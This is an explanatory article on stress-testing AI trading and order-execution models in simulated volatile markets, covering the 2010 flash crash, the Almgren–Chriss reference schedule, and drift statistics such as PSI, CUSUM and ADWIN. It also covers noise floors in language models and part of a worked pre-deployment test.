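# Stress-testing AI trading and order-execution models in simulated volatile markets

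## What is being tested, and why volatile markets are the hard case

A stress test records how an AI trading system's orders or recommendations change when a simulated market becomes volatile. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy or simulation of a market where the system receives prices and sends orders as it would on a live venue, but no order reaches a real exchange. Some sandboxes replay recorded prices, while others contain simulated traders who react to the system's orders. Firms and researchers use sandboxes because severe market stress is rare, and because testing with real orders in a falling market would cost money and could push prices down further for everyone else.

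### Orders, prices and the cost of trading

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order names the worst price its sender will accept and, if nobody meets that price, waits in the book. A market order trades at once against the best waiting orders, whatever their price. Take a share with this book:

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Sellers' price | Shares offered |
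|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | 200 | $100.01 | 200 |
| $99.98 | 300 | $100.02 | 300 |
| $99.97 | 500 | $100.03 | 500 |

The spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, here 2 cents. Depth is the quantity waiting at or near the best price, here 1,000 shares on each side.

Now a fund sends a market order to sell 600 shares. It sells 200 at $99.99, 300 at $99.98 and the last 100 at $99.97. The best remaining buyer offers $99.97, so the fund has pushed the best buying price down by 2 cents. The price change that a trader's own orders cause is called market impact. Some of it fades as new buyers arrive, but part may last, especially if other traders take the sale as a sign of bad news.

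The cost of execution is usually measured by implementation shortfall, the difference between the price when the trader decided to trade and the average price obtained, including costs. If the midpoint of the book was $100.00 when the fund decided to sell, its shares were worth $60,000 then. The sale brought in $59,989, so the shortfall is $11 before fees.

A seller could cut that cost by selling in small pieces and letting the order book refill between sales. But the price may fall in the meantime, and how far it is likely to fall depends on volatility. Realised volatility measures how much a price moved over a period. It equals √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²), where r₁ to rₙ are the returns over n short intervals. For example, five one-minute returns of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 per cent give a realised volatility of about 0.28 per cent. Squaring the returns makes a rise count the same as a fall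 of equal size and gives larger moves disproportionately more weight.

### Execution models and trading models

An execution model receives an order that a person or another system has already decided to place, and it determines when, where and in what pieces to trade it. For example, given an order to sell 60,000 shares by the close, it might send an order for 1,000 shares every five minutes for five hours, choosing a venue and either a limit or a market order for each piece.

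A trading model makes that earlier decision, choosing whether to buy, hold or sell a given asset and in what size. When a language model makes the choice, the system is a trading agent.

One product often contains both a trading model and an order-execution component. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* (2026), a computational hydrologist who had never traded describes a platform he built with an AI coding tool to trade on prediction markets, where a contract pays out if some event happens. A language model estimates the probability of the event, a formula called the Kelly criterion sets the size of the bet, and a separate component routes the orders. For a contract that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar, the formula bets 20 per cent of the capital if the estimated probability is 60 per cent, and 40 per cent if it is 70 per cent. An overestimate of ten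 percentage points can therefore double the position, and the execution component will carry out the larger order just as accurately.

Four kinds of system make trading and execution decisions. The oldest follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as selling at a set percentage of market volume. Supervised forecasters learn from past examples to predict a number, such as the return over the next minute, and a separate rule turns the prediction into an order. Reinforcement-learning policies learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator or on past data, which actions maximize a reward, such as one for keeping shortfall low. Language-model agents take in prices, news and written instructions and return a decision, sometimes calling other software to place the order.

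### What changes when the market turns violent

Suppose bad news arrives and the buyers in the example cancel their orders, then come back with smaller orders at lower prices: 50 shares at $99.90, 100 at $99.80, 150 at $99.60 and 400 at $99.30. The best seller asks $100.10, so the midpoint is still $100.00. The same 600-share market order now brings in $59,705, a shortfall of $295 instead of $11.

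Spread, depth and impact worsen together because all three depend on market makers, the firms that earn the spread by continuously offering both to buy and to sell. In a falling market, these firms risk accumulating assets that are losing value, so they widen their spreads and offer to trade smaller amounts. Each trade then moves the price further, which raises realised volatility and gives market makers more reason to pull back. On 24 August 2015, another volatile morning in US markets, spreads on exchange-traded funds (ETFs) were seven times as wide as their average over the next five trading days, and spreads on options were twice as wide, according to an analysis filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator.

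The usual relationships between asset prices also break down in volatile markets. A model may hold one asset to offset losses on another because their prices have moved independently for years, but in a panic both fall. Prices that normally move together, such as those of an ETF and the shares it owns, can diverge. Data also become less reliable as order traffic surges and price feeds lag, so a model may act on a price that is no longer available.

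Training data drawn mostly from ordinary days contains few of these inputs, and almost never all of them at once. US stock exchanges are open for 390 minutes a day, or about 98,000 minutes a year. A twenty-minute collapse is therefore about 0.02% of a year's data, so a model can forecast those minutes badly and still have a very low average error. A decision tree, a common type of forecaster, sorts each new case into a group of similar training cases and returns that group's average outcome. If the widest spread in the training data was 5 cents, the tree puts a 20-cent spread in the same group as a 5-cent one and, other inputs being equal, produces the same forecast.

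More historical data helps only up to a point, because the next crisis may not resemble the last. The Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that historically unprecedented shocks may be particularly hard for AI models to handle. In such a shock, the inputs alone may be unfamiliar, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes may have changed as well. In the best-documented example, that relationship changed.

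### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. Most of the drop happened within minutes, and the indices then recovered most of the loss. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes the report's summary, which describes the events almost minute by minute.

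Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled investors that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply, was up 22.5 per cent since the opening. The value of waiting buy orders for the E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its execution algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of similar or larger size, the company had used manual orders and algorithms that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

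High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments and rarely hold large positions, absorbed part of the early selling, along with other intermediaries, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs. The high-frequency firms built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold some 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 in all, and the E-Mini fell about 3 per cent. The buying and reselling raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. Under a 9 per cent rule, a jump in volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 lifts sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new long-term buyer has appeared.

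Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and added only about 200 to their holdings. Despite this heavy volume, waiting buy orders had dropped to about $58 million, under 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell a further 1.7 per cent. On a calm day, heavy volume usually means that a large order will find takers. The selling algorithm relied only on that link, which had failed here.

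At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, as prices rose rapidly.

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were real. Some firms told investigators that they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard of and that their strategies were not designed to handle. Some market makers widened their spreads, others offered to trade less, and a significant number left the market. Sell orders were then filled against "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market to satisfy a duty to quote. More than 20,000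 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of minutes before, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) had reported that about 70 per cent of the securities with such falls were ETFs. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

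The seller disputed its part in this. The joint report does not name it, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, whose statement appears in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The company said that its 75,000 contracts were about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. Both points may be true, but its sales should be compared with other selling at the time, not with the day's total. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors who were selling sold a little over 80,000 contracts net, and this one programme accounted for about two fifths of that. Others may share the blame. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulation that included placing large E-Mini orders he meant to cancel. The 9 per cent rule was still flawed, and a test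 in a thin, fast market would have shown this, provided that the simulated traders could react. Replaying recorded prices would not be enough, because they do not fall when a model sells.

### How far AI already trades

The 2010 algorithm was a fixed rule, and much automated trading still involves no meaningful AI. Automated trading is also not universal. In The TRADE's *Beyond the Data*, a trader at T. Rowe Price, a large US asset manager, estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the firm's volume goes through algorithms in a given month.

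Within professional firms, AI mostly informs decisions that other systems or people carry out. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted that algorithmic traders already used decision trees to improve their forecasts, but that autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be in widespread production. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The committee had already asked for further work on AI agents in financial markets because it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

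Small investors have gone further. Robinhood, a US brokerage, introduced tools in May 2026 that let AI agents trade shares for its customers, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Agents Will Soon Trade 'Just Like Humans'* (2026). Moomoo, a rival, had done so in April. Its US chief executive estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute about 20 per cent of its volume by the end of the year, a figure to treat with caution because he is selling the product. AI agents reportedly run more than 30 per cent of accounts on the prediction market Polymarket, but CNA repeats that figure second-hand, and it does not show how much money those accounts trade.

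There is even less evidence on how such systems act under stress. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, a CNBC Africa article on International Monetary Fund research, reports that several AI-driven ETFs traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. Turnover figures cannot show whether the models cut risk exactly as their owners intended or sold in a way nobody had approved. The 2010 algorithm, by contrast, followed its instructions exactly, but the instructions were the problem. A sandbox test mainly checks whether a model still behaves as approved in abnormal markets, so testers first need to decide what the model ought to do in a crisis.

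## What counts as drift, and how it is measured

Model drift is a change in a model's behaviour or accuracy from the baseline at which a firm approved it. To measure drift, a tester needs a rule for what the model should do in each state of the market, and a score for how far the model's decisions depart from that rule. The departure counts as drift only if the score is higher than chance alone would produce.

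### Inputs, outcomes and decisions

Let x stand for the inputs a model sees at one moment, such as the spread, the depth of the book and recent returns. Let y be the outcome it tries to predict, for instance the cost of selling 1,000 shares in the next minute, and let a be its decision. The behaviour of the market then splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(y | x) how likely each outcome is once the inputs are known.

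Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, spreads may widen beyond anything in the training data, while a wide spread still means that trading is expensive. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). During the 2010 flash crash, heavy volume no longer meant that selling was easy, so a model could have misjudged even familiar inputs.

Behavioural drift concerns the model's decisions rather than the market. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the model takes decision a when it sees x, and π\*(a | x) the same probability under the reference policy, which the test treats as correct. Behavioural drift is the difference between π and π\* on the inputs that the market actually produces. It can arise when somebody retrains or updates the model. It can also arise in an unchanged model if the market moves to inputs that the approval test left out and for which π was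 always wrong. A model that predicts prices well can still drift, for example by taking positions twice as large as its mandate allows.

These causes are hard to separate in live data, because a crisis changes the inputs and their link to outcomes within minutes of each other. Faulty data can also look like drift. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warned that the scores banks use to check credit models cannot distinguish a real change in customers from a change in how a characteristic is recorded. A lagging price feed poses the same problem for a trading model. In a sandbox, the tester can change one thing at a time. They can widen the spreads but leave their link to trading costs alone, then keep the inputs ordinary but stop the order book from refilling after each sale, and then delay the feed.

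### Stress response and drift over time

Many crisis tests run one frozen model in a calm market and again in a stressed one. The difference between the runs shows how the model responds to stress, but not whether it drifts over time, because both runs use the same version. To measure drift over time, a tester has to run two versions of the model, or the same service on two dates, in the same stressed market.

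A crossed design allows both comparisons at once. The invented figures below show the share of a sell order each version has completed halfway to the order's deadline.

| | Calm market | Stressed market |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 56% | 79% |
| Current version | 57% | 62% |

The approved version speeds up by 23 percentage points under stress, while the current version speeds up by only 5. The two versions differ by 17 points in the stressed market but by only 1 point in the calm market, so a firm that repeated only its calm-market test would conclude that nothing had changed. Subtracting the approved version's stress response from the current version's (5 − 23 = −18) isolates the part of the change that appears only under stress.

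This comparison works only if both versions face identical scenarios, including the random numbers that drive the simulated traders. Otherwise, one version may have faced a milder crash. Even then, the table cannot show which version is right. For an execution model, that depends on why the market is volatile.

### A reference policy for execution

Suppose a trader has X shares to sell by a deadline T and must weigh market impact against the risk of waiting. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, looked for the schedule that minimizes the expected cost plus a penalty for the variance of that cost. If impact grows in proportion to the speed of selling, the trader minimizes the total over time of ηv² + λσ²x², where v is the current speed of selling and x the number of shares left. The solution is

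x(t) = X sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ ≈ √(λσ²/η)

The symbols mean the following:

- x(t) is the number of shares still to sell at time t.
- σ is the volatility of the price, in dollars per share over one unit of time.
- η is the coefficient of temporary market impact: the amount by which the price received worsens for each extra share sold per unit of time.
- λ is the trader's risk aversion, the extra expected cost that the trader accepts to remove one unit of variance.
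- sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2.

The κ formula is approximate when the trader sells at fixed intervals and becomes exact as the intervals shrink. When κT is close to zero, the trader sells at a nearly constant rate. A larger κT moves more of the selling to the start. Almgren and Chriss call 1/κ the "half-life" of the trade, although about 37 per cent of the order is still unsold after that time when the deadline is distant.

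Suppose κT = 1 in a calm market, and then volatility triples. The right schedule depends on what happens to η:

| Market | Volatility | Impact | κT | Order left at half time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | σ | η | 1 | 44% |
| Volatile, impact unchanged | 3σ | η | 3 | 21% |
| Volatile, impact up ninefold | 3σ | 9η | 1 | 44% |
| Volatile, impact up 36-fold | 3σ | 36η | 0.5 | 48% |
| Volatile, impact down to a ninth | 3σ | η/9 | 9 | 1% |

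If only volatility rises, the trader should trade faster. If impact also rises ninefold, the added cost of trading quickly exactly offsets the added risk of waiting, so the schedule should not change. If impact rises further, the trader should slow down slightly.

The last row may be the one a model learns from ordinary data, though it looks odd. Almgren, in *Optimal Trading with Stochastic Liquidity and Volatility*, considers a market in which each trade brings a little price movement and a chance to deal. When more trades arrive, volatility rises and impact falls, while σ²η stays constant. He regards this as reasonable in normal periods but notes that it can fail severely in exceptional events, when volatility jumps and liquidity disappears together. A model that has learned to sell fast whenever volatility is high would then do so at the worst time. This is concept drift, because the same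 volatility reading now goes with a different cost of trading.

A change in output is therefore not in itself a fault, and sometimes the output should change. Almgren and Chriss point out that when an unexpected event significantly changes how prices behave, the best schedule changes too. In the crossed design above, the approved version completed 79 per cent of the order by half time under stress. That is correct if only volatility tripled. If impact also rose ninefold, the correct figure is 56 per cent, and the current version, at 62 per cent, is much closer to it. In that case, the update's 17-point drift from the approved version is an improvement when measured against the reference policy.

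A tester can use the formula as a reference in a moving market by recomputing it at every step. Almgren calls this a rolling-horizon strategy. The selling speed is v(t) = κx(t) coth(κ(T − t)), where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent and κ comes from the latest values of σ and η. Almgren describes the strategy as a reasonable approximation that is not optimal in general. It is useful for a drift test because it gives a definite selling speed in every market state.

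The answer still depends on λ and η. Almgren says traders rarely derive λ from their real preferences and instead adjust it until the schedule looks sensible. A tester has to fix λ before the run, because choosing another value afterwards can justify many different selling speeds. The impact parameter η is harder to estimate. Almgren suggests recent trading volume as a proxy for liquidity, but in the flash crash a reference policy using that proxy would have sold faster and faster, much as the mutual fund's algorithm did. In a simulator with reactive traders, the tester can avoid this by running each scenario with and without a small order to measure impact directly.

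Trading models have no comparable formula. Their drift is usually measured against a written mandate that limits positions, losses and permitted assets. Experiments on language-model agents score how closely the agents follow such a mandate.

### Comparing the mix of decisions

The population stability index (PSI) compares two distributions over the same categories. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of decisions that fall in category j in the two samples, then

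PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Each term is zero if the shares are equal and positive if they differ. Suppose a trading model's decisions divide 30/50/20 per cent between buying, holding and selling in calm markets, and 10/40/50 per cent under stress. Buying contributes 0.220, holding 0.022 and selling 0.275, so the PSI is about 0.52. This number measures the model's stress response. To get a drift score, the tester compares the 10/40/50 mix with what the reference policy would have done in the same scenarios. If the reference also gives 10/40/50, the score is zero. If it gives 10/70/20, because the mandate is to stop buying but not to dump existing holdings, the score is about 0.44.

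By convention, a PSI below 0.10 is considered harmless, one from 0.10 to 0.25 deserves a look, and one above 0.25 requires action. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who gave them in an example without tying them to sample size or any particular amount of harm. Banks then adopted them to decide when to rebuild their models of borrowers.

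The lines give too many false alarms when samples are small. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, describes how PSI behaves when nothing has changed, a result he credits to Yurdakul and Naranjo. For samples of n and m independent decisions in r categories, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, which has an average of r − 1. With three categories and 30 decisions in each sample, the average PSI without drift is therefore 2 × (1/30 + 1/30), or about 0.13, which is above the warning line. About 47 per cent of such comparisons would exceed 0.10 by chance, and about 15 per cent would exceed 0.25. A tester who accepts one false alarm in twenty should set the line near 0.40. The 0.52 in the example is above that line, but not by much.

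With 1,000 decisions in each sample, the threshold falls to about 0.012. A PSI of 0.03 would then be strong evidence of a real change, even though it counts as harmless under the customary rule.

Potgieter and colleagues show both effects in simulation. With 50 observations in ten equal categories and no shift, PSI reached the 0.25 action line in about 24 per cent of a million simulated samples. With 500 observations and a real shift equivalent to a PSI of 0.1, it almost never reached that line. Their complaint about large samples is weaker than their complaint about small ones, because a shift of 0.1 lies at the edge of the "investigate" band and is not meant to trigger action, though whether it should depends on the model. They propose first deciding how large a shift is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any category, and then testing whether the real shift exceeds it. This makes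 sense for trading decisions because a simulator can produce so many runs that even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

Testers can also misapply the correct law. According to Ba, treating the reference shares as exact when they are estimated from a sample of equal size raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 31 per cent with five categories. An empty category makes the PSI infinite. If the model buys 10 per cent of the time under stress, a sample of 30 decisions has about a 4 per cent chance of containing no purchase. For such cases Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample with the average of the two and so stays finite.

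Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest a simpler score, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category. In the buy, hold and sell example, the overlap is 10 + 40 + 20 = 70 per cent. A risk committee will probably find this easier to discuss than a PSI of 0.52.

### Comparing sizes, individual decisions and losses

PSI counts a sale of one share and a sale of the whole portfolio as the same decision. For quantities such as order size, the usual tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible size, the tester computes the proportion of orders at or below it in each sample. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two proportions. With 30 independent runs on each side, D must exceed about 0.35 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. In large samples, the test detects differences too small to matter. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues,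 the proportion of men among 100,000 bank clients goes from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change at almost any significance level. The test also requires values that can be ranked, so it suits order sizes but not a choice between trading venues.

D measures how many orders changed but ignores how far they moved. If a model always sends orders for 1,000 shares and a new version sends 5 per cent of them for 100,000 instead, D is 0.05. It would also be 0.05 if those orders had gone up to only 1,001 shares. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes the two cases. For two samples of equal size, the tester sorts each from smallest to largest, pairs the values of equal rank and averages the absolute differences. The result is 4,950 shares in the dangerous case and 0.05 shares in the trivial one. Because the distance has units, it has no universal threshold. A single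 extreme order can also dominate it.

All of these measures can miss a complete reversal. If the old version buys in scenarios 1 to 50 and sells in 51 to 100, and the new version does the opposite, the mix of decisions is identical and the PSI is zero. The flip rate, the share of paired decisions that differ when both versions receive the same inputs, is 100 per cent. This pairing is one of the main advantages of a sandbox, since a live market never repeats the same moment. In a simulator that reacts to orders, however, the two versions see different markets after their first differing order, so the tester has to restore a saved market state before each decision. The flip rate also ignores the size of a change, so a switch from holding to selling one share counts as much as a switch from buying to selling everything.

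Firms ultimately care about money, so testers also compare implementation shortfall and tail loss (the average loss in the worst few per cent of scenarios). Almgren and Chriss assume that trading costs are roughly normally distributed and estimate a bad outcome from their mean and variance. At a 95 per cent confidence level, this estimate is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. Extreme returns are more common in a crisis than under a normal distribution, so it is safer to average the worst simulated losses. This takes many runs, because the worst 5 per cent of 200 scenarios is only ten.

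Losses are a poor guide to behaviour because they depend partly on luck. A model that held all its positions through the afternoon of 6 May 2010, despite orders to reduce risk, would have looked excellent by the close because most prices recovered within the hour. Comparing its actions with the reference policy would have shown that it had not followed those orders.

### Monitoring for change over time

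A firm that tests a model every day could miss a trend if it ran a separate comparison each time. It can instead use either of two standard methods to monitor a series of readings, such as the daily gap between the model's shortfall and the reference policy's.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures until they become too large to ignore. The tester first runs the approved model many times to learn the normal average and standard deviation of the reading. Each new reading becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average. The running total then follows

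Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, the readings 0.2, 1.4, 1.1, −0.3 and 1.9 produce totals of 0, 0.9, 1.5, 0.7 and 2.1. If h = 5 and the model's shortfall has permanently worsened by one standard deviation, S grows by 0.5 a day on average and the alarm sounds after about eleven days. This can happen even if no single reading looks unusual. This version detects only increases, so the tester keeps a second total to catch decreases.

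CUSUM needs a known baseline. ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, builds its own from recent data:

1. Add the newest reading, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to a window of past readings.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. For each split, compare the averages of the two parts. Report a change if they differ by more than √((1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of readings in the two parts, n is their total and δ is the false-alarm risk that the tester accepts.
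4. After a change, drop the oldest readings and check again. Otherwise keep the whole window and let it grow.

With δ = 0.05 and 200 readings split in half, the averages of the two halves have to differ by 0.31. With 2,000 readings, a difference of 0.11 is enough. ADWIN therefore reacts quickly to large changes and slowly to small ones. Its weakness for model approval is that once it drops the old readings, the changed behaviour becomes the new normal. If a firm relies on ADWIN alone, its model could end up far from the approved one after several separate alarms. The firm should also keep the approval results as a fixed reference.

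In their standard form, both methods assume that readings are independent, but market readings are not. Volatile hours tend to follow volatile hours, and a model that sold a minute ago is likely to sell again. If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be if the readings were independent. CUSUM then flags ordinary bad spells as lasting change much more often. PSI is also affected, because thirty successive decisions with that correlation carry roughly as much information as ten independent ones, which raises the average no-drift PSI from 0.13 to about 0.4.

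The cleanest way to measure drift is to rerun a fixed set of scenarios every day and treat each scenario, not each decision, as one measurement. Because the scenarios stay the same, the day's market cannot affect the result, and any change beyond the noise must come from the model or the systems around it.

Tracking many metrics also causes false alarms. If a firm tracks 20 independent metrics at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Ba uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. The tester ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the next with 0.005 and so on up to 0.05. Every metric up to the highest rank that passes counts as a finding. The guarantee may weaken when metrics depend on one another in complicated ways, as spreads, shortfall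 and volatility do.

### The noise floor in language models

A rule-based model in a fixed simulation gives the same answer every time, so any difference between two versions' answers reflects a real change in the model. A language model may give different answers to the same inputs, and the amount of variation across repeated runs is its noise floor. A drift score means little until the tester has measured that noise floor.

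Suppose an agent facing a given crash sells in 80 per cent of runs and holds in 20 per cent. Two runs of this unchanged agent disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so if an updated version disagrees with the old one in 33 per cent of runs, there is no sign of drift. If the update instead makes the agent sell every time, the two versions disagree in only 20 per cent of runs. That is less than the old version disagreed with itself, although the behaviour has clearly changed. The tester therefore has to run both versions repeatedly and compare the disagreement between them with the noise floor, which is the average of the disagreement within each version. Here the noise floor is 16 per cent (the mean of 32 and 0), and the 20 per cent disagreement between versions exceeds it. The tester should also measure the noise floor in the stressed scenarios, because an agent that is consistent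 on easy days may be less so when the news is contradictory.

The noise can be large even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word or word fragment. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models at IBM on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and turning questions into database queries. They made 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical answers every time. On the questions about filings, answers were identical in 75 per cent of runs for Llama-3.3-70B, 56 per cent for Mistral Medium and 12.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model.

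Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less suitable for regulated work, but five models are too few to establish a rule about size, especially as they also differ in maker and design. With only 16 runs, a model that gives identical answers every time could still have a true consistency of about 81 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval. The test also required identical text, so a harmless rewording counted as a failure. An agent that always sells but phrases its reasons differently would score badly on this test, even though its flip rate is zero. Despite its title, the paper measures disagreement between repeated runs, not change over time, and none of its tasks involved a decision to trade. It does show that a tester cannot assume the noise floor is zero when the temperature is set to zero.

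Part of the noise comes from the servers. The IBM paper cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. The company traced the variation to batching, in which servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculations, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. Batch sizes depend on how busy the service is, so a noise floor measured on a quiet weekend may be too low for the morning of a crash. But in the IBM tests, one of the small models stayed perfectly consistent whether it handled 1, 4 or 16 requests at once.

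Vendors can also change a model without telling its users. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, cites research by Chen and colleagues that found substantial changes in ChatGPT's accuracy and style between snapshots with the same version name. Software faults can change a model's behavior too. According to Khatchadourian and Franco, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2025 that an error in the software that selects each word had caused random anomalies in its Claude models, but only at certain batch sizes.

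A silent update can easily be mistaken for a market effect. Suppose a tester runs all the calm scenarios on Monday, when the agent sells in 20 per cent of them, and all the stressed scenarios on Thursday, when it sells in 50 per cent. If the vendor made the model more cautious on Wednesday, the agent might have sold in 50 per cent of the calm scenarios on Thursday too. In that case, the test would show a stress response of 30 points when the true response was zero. Running calm and stressed scenarios in random order prevents this, because a mid-test update affects both groups about equally. Repeating some of Monday's calm scenarios at the end also helps, since a change in those results beyond the noise floor cannot come from the market. A firm that hosts a model on its own computers can freeze the version, but it also has to freeze the software that runs the model.

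## How a test is run before deployment, and what the rules require

Once a firm has a reference policy and a way to score departures from it, it can test a model fully. Suppose a broker has retrained an execution model, a reinforcement-learning policy that sells large orders in pieces, and wants to know whether the new version is fit for release. In the test, the model has five hours to sell 60,000 shares. The results below are invented, but the steps suit any trading or execution model. In the EU, the main law on such tests is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. RTS 6 sets the aims of testing and leaves most of the procedure to the firm.

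### From the frozen model to the first scores

The broker first freezes everything that could change the model's output: the model, the code that runs it, the data feeds and the surrounding risk limits. For a language-model agent, it would also freeze the prompts. It then computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can later check that the version on the trading desk is the one that passed the test. RTS 6 requires firms to record every material change to their trading software, including the date, what changed, and who made and approved it.

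Before the first run, the tester writes down the reference policy and the pass marks so that a team in a hurry to release cannot later find a reason to discount a bad result. Here the reference is the Almgren–Chriss schedule, with a fixed risk aversion and current values for volatility and market impact. The tester adds rules for events the formula does not cover. If the exchange halts trading in the share, for example, the model should cancel its waiting orders and later spread the unsold shares over the remaining time. To pass, the model's average progress at half time must be within 5 percentage points of the reference in every scenario, and it must never exceed a risk limit or sell more than 60,000 shares. The tester also caps the average shortfall in the worst 5 per cent of runs.

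The choice of scenarios matters as much as their severity. The tester includes two of the volatile markets from the earlier Almgren–Chriss example, one with unchanged impact and one with impact nine times as high. A model that uses only volatility to judge the market cannot pass both. Another scenario delays the price feed by two seconds, and the tester keeps several more hidden from the developers until the end.

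Each scenario runs many times, and each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices of the simulated traders. Using the same seeds for the calm and stressed versions removes much of the random variation from the comparison. Suppose progress at half time varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s = 8 points, and calm and stressed results from the same seed have a correlation of ρ = 0.75. Their difference then has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)), or 5.7 points. With unrelated seeds, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 11.3 points, so the tester would need four times as many runs for the same precision. The method works best when each simulated trader has its own stream of random numbers. If they all share one stream, a single extra order can shift every later draw, and the calm and stressed runs soon have little randomness in common.

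The tester also repeats some runs with the same seed to obtain the noise floor. Here the repeats differ by about 2 points, because messages between the broker's servers do not always arrive in the same order. The scores are as follows:

| Scenario | Reference: sold by half time | Model: sold by half time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 56% | 57% | Pass |
| Volatility triples | 79% | 77% | Pass |
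| Volatility triples, impact up ninefold | 56% | 78% | Fail |
| The same, with prices two seconds late | 56% | 80% | Fail |

The model trades faster when volatility rises, regardless of how much trading costs. Delayed prices add only 2 points, which is within the noise, so the delay is not the main problem.

### Finding the cause and testing again

The fault could be in the model, the software that prepares its inputs, the simulator or the reference policy. To find it, the tester returns to a saved moment in a failed run and changes one input at a time. Raising the volatility makes the model's next order larger, as expected, but widening the spread from 5 cents to 20 doesn't change the order. The tester traces this to a filter, meant to remove faulty quotes, that reduces every spread above 5 cents to 5. The model has never received a wider spread in training or in the test.

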